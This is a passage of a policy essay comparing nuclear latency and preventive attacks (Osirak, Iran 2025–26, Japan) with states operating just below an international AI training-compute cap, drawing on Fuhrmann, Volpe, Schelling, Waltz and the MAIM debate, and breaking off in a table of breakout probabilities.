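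Another reason could be that both studies averaged over very different countries. The Netherlands and Saddam Hussein's Iraq were both latent in the 1980s, but other governments saw them very differently. If latency helps restrained states and hurts those racing to a bomb, the average effect will depend on how many of each kind a study includes.

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, tries to separate the two groups and see what changes when a country becomes latent. For one test, he measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010, a standard indicator of how far their foreign policies agree. He used matching to compare pairs where one rival became latent with similar pairs where this did not happen. He then used difference-in-differences to compare how much agreement changed in each set of pairs. For example, if agreement rose by 10% in the first set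 and by 2% in the second, he would attribute the extra 8 percentage points to latency.

Agreement between a newly latent state and its rival improved by 8 to 12% over at least the first six years if the state was restrained, but worsened by 10 to 32% if it was racing to build a bomb. Fuhrmann also found that restrained latent states had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states that were American allies eventually hosted more US troops. Racing states deterred crises and conflict much less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

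Voting alike at the United Nations is very different from deciding not to invade, so the crisis results are more relevant to the theory. The figures for racing states may also have another explanation. A government might start racing because it expects trouble with a rival, and the two states' votes would then probably move apart even if latency had no effect.

The measure of restraint is the weakest point. Fuhrmann classes a programme as unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, treat it as a high priority with broad domestic support and do not intend to reverse course. The measure is based on what the latent state is doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believe. When asked about this in a talk, Fuhrmann agreed that governments, and officials within one government, interpret the same programme differently, as Israeli officials have with Iran's. He therefore regards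 the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

The evidence that other governments react to latency is stronger than the evidence that their reactions help the latent state. These reactions include American sanctions, troop deployments and attacks on nuclear plants, only some of which that state would welcome. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* itself predicts that the benefits may be small and inconsistent. Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, comes to a similar view in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*. He accepts that latency seems to provide at least some deterrence but calls the concept slippery.

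### Getting concessions from allies

Latency may give a state more leverage over an ally than over an adversary. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) studies states that used the prospect of a bomb to get concessions from the United States. Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme unrestricted while it sought the return of Okinawa, and Italy did the same to get more military assistance through NATO. In the early 1970s, South Korea tried to acquire the means to produce plutonium to prevent a withdrawal of American troops. North Korea, an adversary, asked for energy assistance in the early 1990s in return for not producing plutonium for weapons.

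Volpe argues that such a state must convince Washington both that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and that it won't if it gets what it wants. A state with little nuclear technology can't make the threat credible, while one very close to a bomb will struggle to make the promise credible. He finds a "sweet spot" in between, around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. Even then, success is not assured. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, says that some states won concessions from superpowers but many others tried and failed.

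This partly contradicts Fuhrmann, who thinks that being technologically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, provided the state can reassure others. Both may be right, because a state facing invasion has an obvious reason to carry out its threat, while one that wants more military aid has to persuade its ally that it would build a bomb if refused.

For latency to give a state leverage over an ally, the ally also has to object to the bomb. Fuhrmann points out that Trump has endorsed a Japanese nuclear weapon in the past. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer use the prospect of a bomb to put pressure on Washington, although that prospect might still worry China or North Korea.

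### Threatening to exceed a compute cap

No state has threatened to exceed a compute cap, so applying the nuclear theory to compute is an inference. For example, a state at the cap could warn a rival that it will train beyond the cap if the rival cuts off its chip supply.

Being close to a capability gives a state leverage only if it has enough chips. A state with 100,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's training-compute cap a thousandfold in 17 weeks, but a late entrant with 2,000 could not make much of a threat, even if its permitted models were just as good.

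The state must also be willing to carry out its threat. In Gan's main example, each of two countries gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 in an open race. An announced breakout would presumably start a race, so the state would lose 1.5 to make its rival lose the same. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if the rival's action has already reduced the value of complying to below 1.0, a loss of more than 60%. This assumes that the action doesn't also reduce the state's payoff from a race. Such a threat might deter an invasion or a complete chip embargo, but would be unlikely to deter a tariff or a minor breach of the treaty.

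A secret breakout is more tempting. In the same example, it is worth 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time. With even odds of discovery, that averages 2.1, so a provocation that left the state worse off by more than 0.4 would make cheating worthwhile. But if the state announced in advance that it might cheat, its rivals would watch it more closely and discovery would become more likely.

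Very weak monitoring creates the opposite problem. If the chance of discovery is below the 32% that Gan's agreement needs, a state would cheat even if unprovoked. Its rival would then expect a breakout whatever it did, and would have no reason to give in. Volpe describes the same dilemma, in which making breakout more attractive also makes a state's threat to break out more believable and its promise not to less so.

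The threat could also fail because the rival is more worried about someone else. Fuhrmann gives the example of North Korea, which probably expected its 2006 nuclear test to increase South Korea's interest in a bomb but went ahead because it feared the United States. Similarly, a smaller state's threat to exceed the cap would probably do little to restrain the United States or China if they were reacting to each other.

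### The danger to the state that breaks out

A country that builds a nuclear bomb faces political penalties and some risk of accidents, but owning the bomb is unlikely to destroy the country. Training a model far beyond the cap could itself be dangerous, if the cap's supporters are right. The human extinction that MIRI fears would kill the people of the country that built the model too. For a government that shared this fear, threatening to train such a model would be more like threatening nuclear war than threatening to build a bomb.

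This makes the threat harder to believe. Gan's payoffs already include a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race. With the 80% risk in his simulations, very few provocations would justify starting one.

On the other hand, an unlikely threat can still deter if the harm would be great enough, as *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* notes about deterrence in general. Gan found that, with the higher risks, the leader would at first rather tolerate a breakout than restart the race. A government that seemed reckless, or that sincerely didn't believe in the danger, could exploit this reluctance. So although the danger makes breakout less likely, it also gives the other side more reason to concede.

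Cold War strategists studied a similar problem. Because threatening a nuclear-armed rival with nuclear war could be suicidal, they considered how a government might gradually raise the risk of a disaster neither side wanted, which they called brinkmanship. A state at the cap could try this by connecting its chips into one large cluster, then training at twice the limit, then at ten times. The cap in the MIRI draft is so low that the first steps would be almost harmless. That would make them easy to take, but they would worry a rival mainly as a sign of what might come next.

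How much the danger of larger models weakens a state's threat to build them depends on what the models can do before they become hard to control. If they give a military or economic advantage well before that point, a state could threaten to train models just large enough to gain it, at little risk to itself. If the advantage and the danger arrive together, only a government that doubted the danger could make the threat convincingly. Latent deterrence would then be weakest among states that accepted the cap because they all feared AI, and stronger where some accepted it only as part of a bargain.

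Threatening a delayed attack looks harder than threatening only to break out. Many wars could be decided within 17 weeks, and an enemy could stop the training run by cutting the data centre's power. A state with more chips could finish sooner, but it still wouldn't know in advance what weapon it would get. By one simulator's estimate, a bomb the size of Hiroshima's would kill about 84,000 people if it exploded over Houston. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a model that hasn't been trained, and an attacker may find a vague threat easier to dismiss.

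### Doubt and hidden weights

Doubt seems better suited to AI, because a trained model is so easy to hide. Rivals could never completely rule out that a government had stolen a forbidden model, kept a strong one from before the treaty or trained one in secret. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have shown in a game-theoretic model that a state without nuclear weapons can have an incentive to keep others guessing to deter an attack. A state at the cap could have the same incentive, and could bluff about a model it didn't have.

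Monitoring would limit the bluff. If inspectors knew how many chips a state had and how it had used them, its rivals could work out the largest model it might have trained in secret. Any larger model would have to be stolen or trained before monitoring began. Rivals would also have to judge what the hidden model could do, which is difficult even for developers with full access to their own models. The state could demonstrate the model, perhaps through an unusually sophisticated cyberattack, but this would prove the violation.

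The larger problem is that doubt could destroy the agreement. In Gan's model, a country restarts its own programme when it discovers that its rival is cheating. Real governments might not wait for proof, so hints from one state could be enough to start a race. Even a state that complies fully and never hints could attract suspicion, because it can't prove that it has no forbidden weights. It could then face the hostility that doubt provokes without having sought the deterrence.

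### What restraint would look like at the cap

A nuclear threshold state can show restraint by not taking steps that have no civilian purpose. AI development has few such steps. A forbidden model needs the same chips, data and code as a permitted one, and companies would have commercial reasons to keep improving all three. A team working out how to train at a hundred times the cap would look more suspicious, but inspectors could easily miss it.

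Slower connections between chips may be a better signal. They would be a small handicap for a state that mainly wants to run existing models for customers and a much larger one for a state planning a large training run, so they would help rivals tell the two apart. Fuhrmann reasons similarly about resolve, arguing that an action is convincing when a less determined state would not take it. A state could also own fewer chips than the treaty allows, though this would be a serious loss even for a state with no intention of breaking out.

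Such a state would still have some leverage. If it had 100,000 H100s, it would have to replace the cabling before it could start the 17-week run. Recabling and training together would take somewhat longer than the few months that Fuhrmann thinks a state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant may need to build a bomb. If its fast connections were still intact, it could exceed the cap within hours, and perhaps nobody would believe its promise not to.

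Rivals would still have to believe that a state was restraining itself, and this could be harder than in the nuclear case. The leading AI companies were competing to build more capable models before any cap existed, so other governments might assume that only the treaty was holding these companies back. Fuhrmann's test for whether a state is racing depends on a decision by its political leaders. Under a compute cap, the leaders might be restrained while a company in their country secretly prepared to break out, so a rival would have to judge the intentions of both.

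Bargaining with an ally might be more practical. A medium-sized country could tell the United States that it would leave the treaty and train larger models unless it received more chips, access to American models or a stronger security guarantee. The country wouldn't need to survive a war long enough to carry out the threat, and the United States would have a reason to agree if it wanted to keep the number of developers small. A country with 2,000 chips would probably get little this way, but one that had started building a large data centre might get more. Governments that expected this would have a reason to build computing capacity even if they did not want to exceed the cap.

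## Preventive attack on threshold states

Being close to a bomb may give a state leverage, but it can also give rivals a reason to attack. A preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Governments tend to call such attacks pre-emptive, which Scott Silverstone considers a dangerous confusion. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, he explains that a pre-emptive attacker has signs that an enemy is about to strike, while a preventive attacker worries about what the enemy may be able to do later.

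### Why attack early

A state that attacks preventively expects its rival to be harder to stop later. An air force might destroy a single unfinished reactor today, but in five years the rival could have several plants, some of them underground, or a bomb to retaliate with. The rival may promise never to build a bomb, but other governments can't be sure that the promise is sincere or that its next leaders will keep it. If a government expects to need force eventually, it will want to attack while an attack can still succeed.

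A simple inequality shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance that the rival gets the bomb if nobody attacks, p′ the chance if somebody does, L the harm to the attacker if the rival succeeds, and C the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if:

(p − p′) · L > C

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20. If the rival seems to be racing to a bomb, p, the probability that it gets one, might be 90%. An attack that cut this to 50% would reduce the expected loss by 40, twice C. If the rival is only keeping its options open, p might be 10%. Bombing it could convince its leaders that they need a bomb and raise p to 30%, so the attack would do harm even if C were zero. This calculation leaves out the value of delaying the bomb, which can be considerable. The attacker has to guess p both with and without an attack, so its decision depends heavily on how the programme looks from outside.

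The prospect of a bomb can also cause a war over a separate dispute. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* points out that a country may want to settle such a dispute by force before its rival's bargaining power grows.

### Which programmes states have attacked

Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants. Many came to nothing. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several of these cases and some later ones:

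| Attacker and target | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Early 1960s | Washington considered even tactical nuclear weapons, but thought the military costs too high |
| Soviet Union, South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| Israel, Iraq | 1981 | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor |
| India, Pakistan | 1982–87 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off; officials feared foreign condemnation |
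| United States, North Korea | 1994 | Washington considered force but made a deal |
| Israel, Syria | 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor before it began operating |

Fuhrmann finds that attacks on nuclear facilities are more likely when the two countries have a history of violent conflict and the target is authoritarian. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and had poor relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. Every non-nuclear state whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies considered or built a bomb. The attackers' identity may explain this as much as the targets' form of government, because the United States and Israel carried out most of the strikes and had few democratic enemies.

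Whether a state attacks also depends on feasibility. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site, a reactor that was not yet running, so bombing it carried little risk of spreading radioactive material. Fuhrmann expected enrichment and reprocessing to protect a country to some extent, because countries that have mastered them usually have many sites. Brazil, for example, has nine sensitive fuel-cycle facilities in four of its states. Centrifuges are also easy to hide. Before the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge components under a rose bush in his garden.

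In Fuhrmann's later work on latent states, those at risk of attack are mainly the ones actively pursuing a bomb. That fits the inequality, because a rival gains little from bombing a state that would probably have stayed non-nuclear. But a civilian purpose has not always protected a plant. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and Osirak was officially a civilian research reactor.

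### Osirak

France supplied the Osirak reactor for peaceful use, and IAEA inspections should have made it difficult to use for a weapon. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have produced three, four or five bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Analysts still disagree about whether the attack slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb or spurred it on. Its defenders argue that it took away Saddam's best source of plutonium, and note that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, found that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, through uranium enrichment. Both sides may therefore be partly right, because the attack made Saddam more determined to build a bomb but also made one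 harder to build.

The attack on Osirak also made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Inspectors could visit the reactor, but they did not know about much of what replaced it. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, it missed some because its planners did not know where those facilities were, or that they existed.

### Iran from 2018 to the bombing of 2025

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, and in 2021 started enriching uranium to 60%. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes this as hedging. Iran had halted its secret weapons programme in 2003, partly for fear of attack, and had since concentrated on enrichment. By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, Iran could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for a first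 bomb within weeks.

In the regional conflict that followed, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran's ability to build a bomb appears at first to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by its proxies. During 2024, however, the conflict wore down Iran's other military capabilities, and its leaders increasingly saw the nuclear programme as a weakness to protect. They tried to lower tensions while quietly advancing their work on a weapon. Until mid-2024, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

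On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. The campaign lasted twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, but said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

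The American decision shows how one attack can create a reason for another. According to Lawfare, the United States joined in amid growing concern that Israel's strikes might push Iran towards building a weapon. In the inequality, this means Israel's attack had raised the American estimate of p.

### The war of 2026 and the loss of inspection

It is unclear what happened to Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing, and Iran has not said where it is. Uranium at 60% needs so little further enrichment to reach weapons grade that a small hidden plant could do it. Destroying large plants therefore gives limited protection if the uranium survives.

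The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that is still unresolved. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that President Trump said he launched it partly to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. American and Israeli officials, who called the war pre-emptive, also cited Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups and its violent suppression of protests. Because the attackers had so many motives, this war is weaker evidence about nuclear latency than the 2025 campaign.

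In June 2026, Vice-President Vance said that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return (*Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks*, The Straits Times, 2026). But in November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the bombed sites until the war had permanently ended. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*, adds that the IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it contains nuclear material. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

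Diplomacy continues. Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials on 3 December to coordinate contacts with Iran, whose president said the next day that the country was still ready for dialogue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance coordinates diplomatic outreach to Iran through Qatar, UAE*.

Iranian thinking about the bomb also seems to be changing. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, cites an October 2025 interview in which Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support developing a bomb. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad 2026), a paper for the German institute SWP, describes a shift from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. This resembles a move from threatening to build a bomb to keeping enemies unsure whether one exists,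 which is easier without inspectors. There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the inspectors' absence to move towards a weapon.

### Latency or lack of restraint

On one reading, Iran's latency itself invited the 2025 attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025. It adds that Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions for successful latent deterrence: it could make fissile material, the stakes were high, and its programme was not clearly aimed at a bomb.

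On the other reading, Iran did not clearly meet the last condition. It was enriching uranium to a level with few peaceful uses, its officials were talking about building weapons, and it had run a secret weapons programme in the past. In December 2024 the head of the IAEA called the acceleration of its enrichment "dramatic". A rival could reasonably have thought that Iran was not holding back.

Fuhrmann's definition does not fit this reading well, because he counts a programme as unrestrained only when leaders have decided to build the bomb, and nobody has shown that Iran's leaders had. It is more plausible that rivals act on how restrained a state looks. But this argument would be circular if analysts concluded that a state looked unrestrained because someone attacked it. They would need to judge restraint by signs that were visible before the attack, such as the enrichment level and public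 threats.

By those signs, Iran's history gives the second reading some support. Nobody bombed Iran's plants while it complied with the 2015 deal, even though it had working centrifuges, hostile neighbours and no great power pledged to defend it. But enriching to 60% both reduced Iran's restraint and increased its latency, so the case can't separate their effects.

The timing suggests that Iran's weakness was a third influence. Iran made its early threats without suffering a strike on its nuclear plants. Israel attacked after Iran had tried to reduce tensions, when Iran's allies and conventional forces were much weaker. Attacking had become less risky, which could make it worthwhile even if Iran's intentions had not changed. Probably all three factors mattered.

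### Why nobody has attacked Japan

Japan has enough plutonium on its own territory for roughly a thousand bombs, while Iran had enough uranium for about nine. If latency alone provoked attacks, Japan should have been at greater risk than Iran. Japan has also shown far more restraint.

But Japan also has an American alliance, and an attack on its plants could mean war with the United States. China, Russia and North Korea would therefore think a Japanese bomb unlikely and an attack very dangerous. Japan is also a democracy and has not fought a war since 1945. Any of these could explain why it has not been attacked. The comparison shows that a state can have a great deal of latency without being attacked, but not that restraint would have been enough to protect Japan without the alliance.

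### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Some AI strategists expect preventive attacks on AI projects too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival make a bid for AI dominance. A rival in control of a vastly more powerful AI could threaten every other state's survival, as could the AI itself if the rival lost control of it. Other states would disable the project first, by secretly degrading its training runs or by physically attacking its data centres. Each great power would know this, so none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

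Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND and two colleagues think the threat would not work. Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not believable. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. And a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough might be able to block the attack.

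Mazarr also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. With no clear trigger for a strike, each side would watch the other with near paranoia. He would rather both governments promised not to attack each other's AI projects and made their own harder to destroy by dispersing and protecting them.

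Part of his case depends on AI advancing in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment offers a decisive lead. That assumption looks less secure now that METR has estimated Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster progress may not be sudden, but it leaves less time to recognise a dangerous lead. His objections about targets and intelligence don't depend on this assumption.

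The objection about targets is strongest against an attempt to stop a country's whole AI industry. Stopping one training run might require hitting only one data centre, or corrupting its software. The nuclear precedent for such sabotage is the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Around 2010 it wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer could recover faster than Iran did if it regularly saved copies of a partly trained model and had other chips to continue training on.

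### Judging a state at the cap

A compute cap, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were not writing about, would change their argument. It would set the clear threshold that Mazarr finds missing, since any training run above the limit would be a violation. Under the MIRI draft, large clusters would be in declared facilities, so an attacker would also know where most of the targets were.

Even a clear legal threshold would be a poor trigger for war. Many public models already exceed the MIRI cap, so hardly anyone would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over a run at twice that level. A much larger run might justify an attack, but nobody knows at what size runs become dangerous.

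Knowing a state's capacity would not reveal its intentions. The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and governments still disagreed about whether Iran was building a bomb. Inspectors might count a state's chips just as precisely and leave the same doubt. Iran's enrichment to 60% at least gave its rivals a warning, whereas preparations to exceed the cap would look much like ordinary business.

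Other states would therefore find it easier than with Iran to measure how far a state at the cap could go, but probably harder to tell whether it intended to break out. They would also have much less time to decide whether to attack. Four years passed between Iran's first enrichment to 60% and the bombing of its plants, whereas even a run a thousand times over the cap might take a well-equipped state only 17 weeks. Once the run was over, the state could copy the weights to another site, so destroying the data centre would achieve little. Israel had a similar reason to bomb reactors before they started up.

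A government that waited for proof might act too late to stop a breakout, so it would be tempted to attack on suspicion, for example when a rival replaced the slow connections between its chips. A slower breakout would reduce this temptation, because if the rival needed a year to prepare, other governments would have time to ask for an inspection or threaten sanctions before anyone considered force.

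An attack could also destroy the monitoring that the treaty depends on. After the June 2025 attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of the country's most important nuclear material. A state whose data centres had been bombed would probably expel its inspectors, and could then hide its surviving chips. Chips are harder to replace than data, so the attack might still delay a large training run, but other governments would know less about what the state was doing.

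### Which states would be most exposed

Great powers would be fairly safe from open attack. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear plants before China had a bomb, but decided against it. Both countries now have nuclear arsenals. Secret sabotage would be less dangerous than air strikes, but the victim might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

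A small late entrant would be easier to bomb. It might have no way to retaliate and only one large data centre, as Iraq and Syria each had one main nuclear site. But bombing it would often be pointless, since it would have too few chips to go far beyond the cap quickly. It might instead steal a strong model, but destroying its data centre would not prevent the theft, and it would need only a few chips to run the model.

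The most exposed state would probably be one between these extremes, with no nuclear weapons or powerful ally, a history of conflict with a stronger country, and a data centre large enough to matter. The risk would be greatest during construction, which would take at least several months, because rivals could see the site and strike before any forbidden training began. They might attack even if the state only wanted to sell AI services, just as Osirak's civilian status did not protect it.

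Force could be unnecessary if an American company owned the late entrant's chips and could switch them off remotely, because the US government could order the company to do so.

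## Whether many threshold states are more dangerous than a few

A compute cap could leave many states able to break out at the same time. If the cap then began to fail, each might want to move before the others did, and a larger number of such states might make the failure more likely or harder to contain. These are the last two premises of the argument against letting everyone catch up. The nearest nuclear parallel is a hypothetical world in which every nuclear power has given up its bombs but could rebuild them. Strategists have argued about versions of that world since 1946. There is also a historical record of how often states that came close to building a bomb went on to build one.

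### Spreading the plants

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written for the US government in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own every plant that could make material for bombs. But each plant would have to be in some country, and the authority could not defend it against that country's army. If all the plants stayed in the United States, other countries would have to trust American intentions or secretly build their own.

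The committee proposed putting similar plants in several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain little, because other governments could seize theirs. Seizure would also be "a clear signal of warlike intent" and would give the others time to react. The United States would lose its monopoly, but the committee expected that to happen within five to twenty years anyway. Until the new plants were ready, the American ones would stay where they were, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan broke down early.

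The plan failed at the United Nations. The committee thought that spreading the capacity to break out would make the agreement safer, which runs against the case for keeping states below a compute cap. But this relied on breakout being slow enough for the other states to catch up. Similarly, in Gan's model, two equally capable countries can sustain a pause only if building a decisive lead takes many months.

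### Deterrence by the ability to rearm

Jonathan Schell took up a similar idea in *The Abolition* (1984), which *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) discusses at length. Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government to enforce the ban. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make them, so he proposed to rely on it. The former nuclear powers would stay at an agreed level of readiness to rearm, and "factory would deter factory", because a country that secretly rebuilt its arsenal would soon face rebuilt arsenals elsewhere. Each power's ability to rearm would have to survive an attack. Schell also wanted well-tested missile defences, which could hold off the small, untested force that a cheat might assemble in secret.

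Mazarr, who later criticised the threat to sabotage AI projects, edited a 1997 book on a milder version called virtual nuclear arsenals. States would store their warheads, missiles and guidance systems separately, and could assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A well-equipped state at a compute cap would be in much the same position, because it would have all the parts of a forbidden training run but would have agreed not to combine them.

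The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn saw advantages and dangers in the ability to rearm. He thought that a country able to mobilise quickly could leave others with nothing to gain from cheating on an arms treaty. But he also warned in 1960 that if disarmament broke down, the side ahead in the race to rearm might feel compelled to end it by attacking its opponent. He pointed out that a few hidden bombs would make little difference between countries with large arsenals, but could be decisive if nobody else had any.

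A small violation of a compute cap is more like one in a world of large nuclear arsenals than one in a disarmed world. Every state at the cap would already have capable models, so a rival's training run at twice the limit would probably not upset the balance of power, though a run at a thousand times the limit might.

### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling doubted that the ability to rearm would keep the peace. He pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before the Second World War ended. In a disarmed world, he argued, every responsible government would have to assume that the others would start rearming as soon as war seemed likely, so all of them would rush to rearm.

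The first country to get a few bombs could use them on its rivals' nuclear facilities, or threaten to unless the rivals let inspectors find and dismantle everything. It could also strike the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Schelling therefore expected the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen others to keep rearmament plans on high alert, with regular drills and lists of foreign targets. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote. But he thought the rivals might instead quickly agree to rearm together, up to a minimum deterrent, under the inspections that had verified their disarmament.

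The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was just as sceptical. Ford quotes his reply to Schell, from *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1997), that factories can't deter factories and only what they produce can. Waltz worried that an aggressor might seize territory while its victim was still rearming. The victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to get the territory back, and the threat might not be believed. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz adds that all states would have a strong incentive to cheat on a ban because some might. He expected a "mad scramble to rearm" if a state later felt its existence was in danger.

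Waltz, however, was not worried about the number of nuclear-armed states, and subtitled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) "More May Be Better". He thought a state that can build bombs but has none needs to hurry, unlike a state whose bombs can survive an attack. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan says Waltz exaggerates how much nuclear weapons contribute to peace. But if Waltz is right about the incentive to hurry, even two threshold states would be dangerous.

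Whether this carries over to AI depends on what advantage the first state to exceed the cap would gain over the others. A bomb can destroy a rival's enrichment plant, but a more capable model wouldn't obviously let its owner stop a rival's training run, though it might help with sabotage. A model that could automate AI research might keep its owner ahead without any attack. If a breakout gave a state neither of these advantages, states would have much less reason to go first, and the third premise would be weak.

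### Replies to Schelling

*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009) argues that Schelling overrates a handful of bombs. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but wars have ended when armies were defeated. Governments that had agreed to disarm would presumably have accepted this. They would also have improved their relations and arranged a swift conventional response to violations. They would still have plans to rearm, but would weigh the consequences before carrying them out.

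He is probably right that countries as hostile as Schelling's scenario implies would not disarm completely. But relations can get worse after a treaty is signed, and a compute cap might not require good relations to begin with, since two rivals could sign one because both feared AI and still remain rivals.

Mazarr thought a rearmament race would be fairly stable, because countries were very unlikely to plan to launch each weapon as soon as they had assembled it. Ford is not reassured by this, because the winner of the race might have a strong reason to strike before the loser was ready, whatever its official plans had been.

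Sagan (2009) argues in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* that the possibility of rearmament is dangerous in a crisis between two states, but also gives each a reason not to rearm, because the other could do the same. He expects stricter enforcement after disarmament than today. Some leaders are now complacent about new nuclear states because they trust large arsenals to deter them, and without those arsenals every major power would be more afraid. He adds that inspectors would have to be able to detect any state that began to rearm.

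Sagan quotes the British strategist Michael Quinlan, who thought it imprudent to count on the "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that such a system would require. Sagan replies that a world with many nuclear arsenals requires even more of it.

Fuhrmann is cautiously optimistic. His research on real latent states gives him some reason to think such states could deter one another in a disarmed world, and countries with no assembled bombs can't launch one by accident. But latency would be little help against a very quick invasion. He says his findings alone can't show whether a disarmed world would be safer.

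Even if Schell were right about everything else, Ford's further objection would apply. The prospect of others rearming deters a state that wants to get ahead of them, but does much less to deter one that wants bombs for prestige or for protection against a stronger conventional army. Similarly, a government that wanted larger AI models for economic growth might exceed a compute cap even if it expected its rivals to do the same. A company that only wanted a better product might care more about its rivals' response, since it could lose its market advantage.

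### From two states to many

Much of the theory of nuclear stability assumes two sides. In 2000, Roberts argued in *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability* that stability among more than two nuclear powers needed fresh study. Ten states form 45 pairs, and each state may also have to consider several rivals acting together. Ford borrows Roberts's phrase "wildfire" proliferation for a possible vicious circle in which each state's preparations to rearm give the others a reason to speed up their own.

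A larger group of threshold states could also make governments slower to respond to a violation. Ford cites the defence analyst Peter Wilson, who asked which American president would restart bomb production if doing so would immediately set off rearmament around the world. The former weapons inspector David Kay thought governments might avoid finding a violation at all if the consequences were severe enough. He gave the example of Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Versailles Treaty between the world wars.

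A state that expected this hesitation would be more tempted to cheat, which weakens the deterrence that Schell relied on. But hesitation also makes it less likely that one violation, or one false alarm, would end the whole agreement.

### A calculation

The simplest case for worrying about numbers is that more states mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of n states has a probability p of breaking out in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one breakout is:

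1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2%, which is only an illustration, this gives:

| States at the cap | At least one breakout in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |

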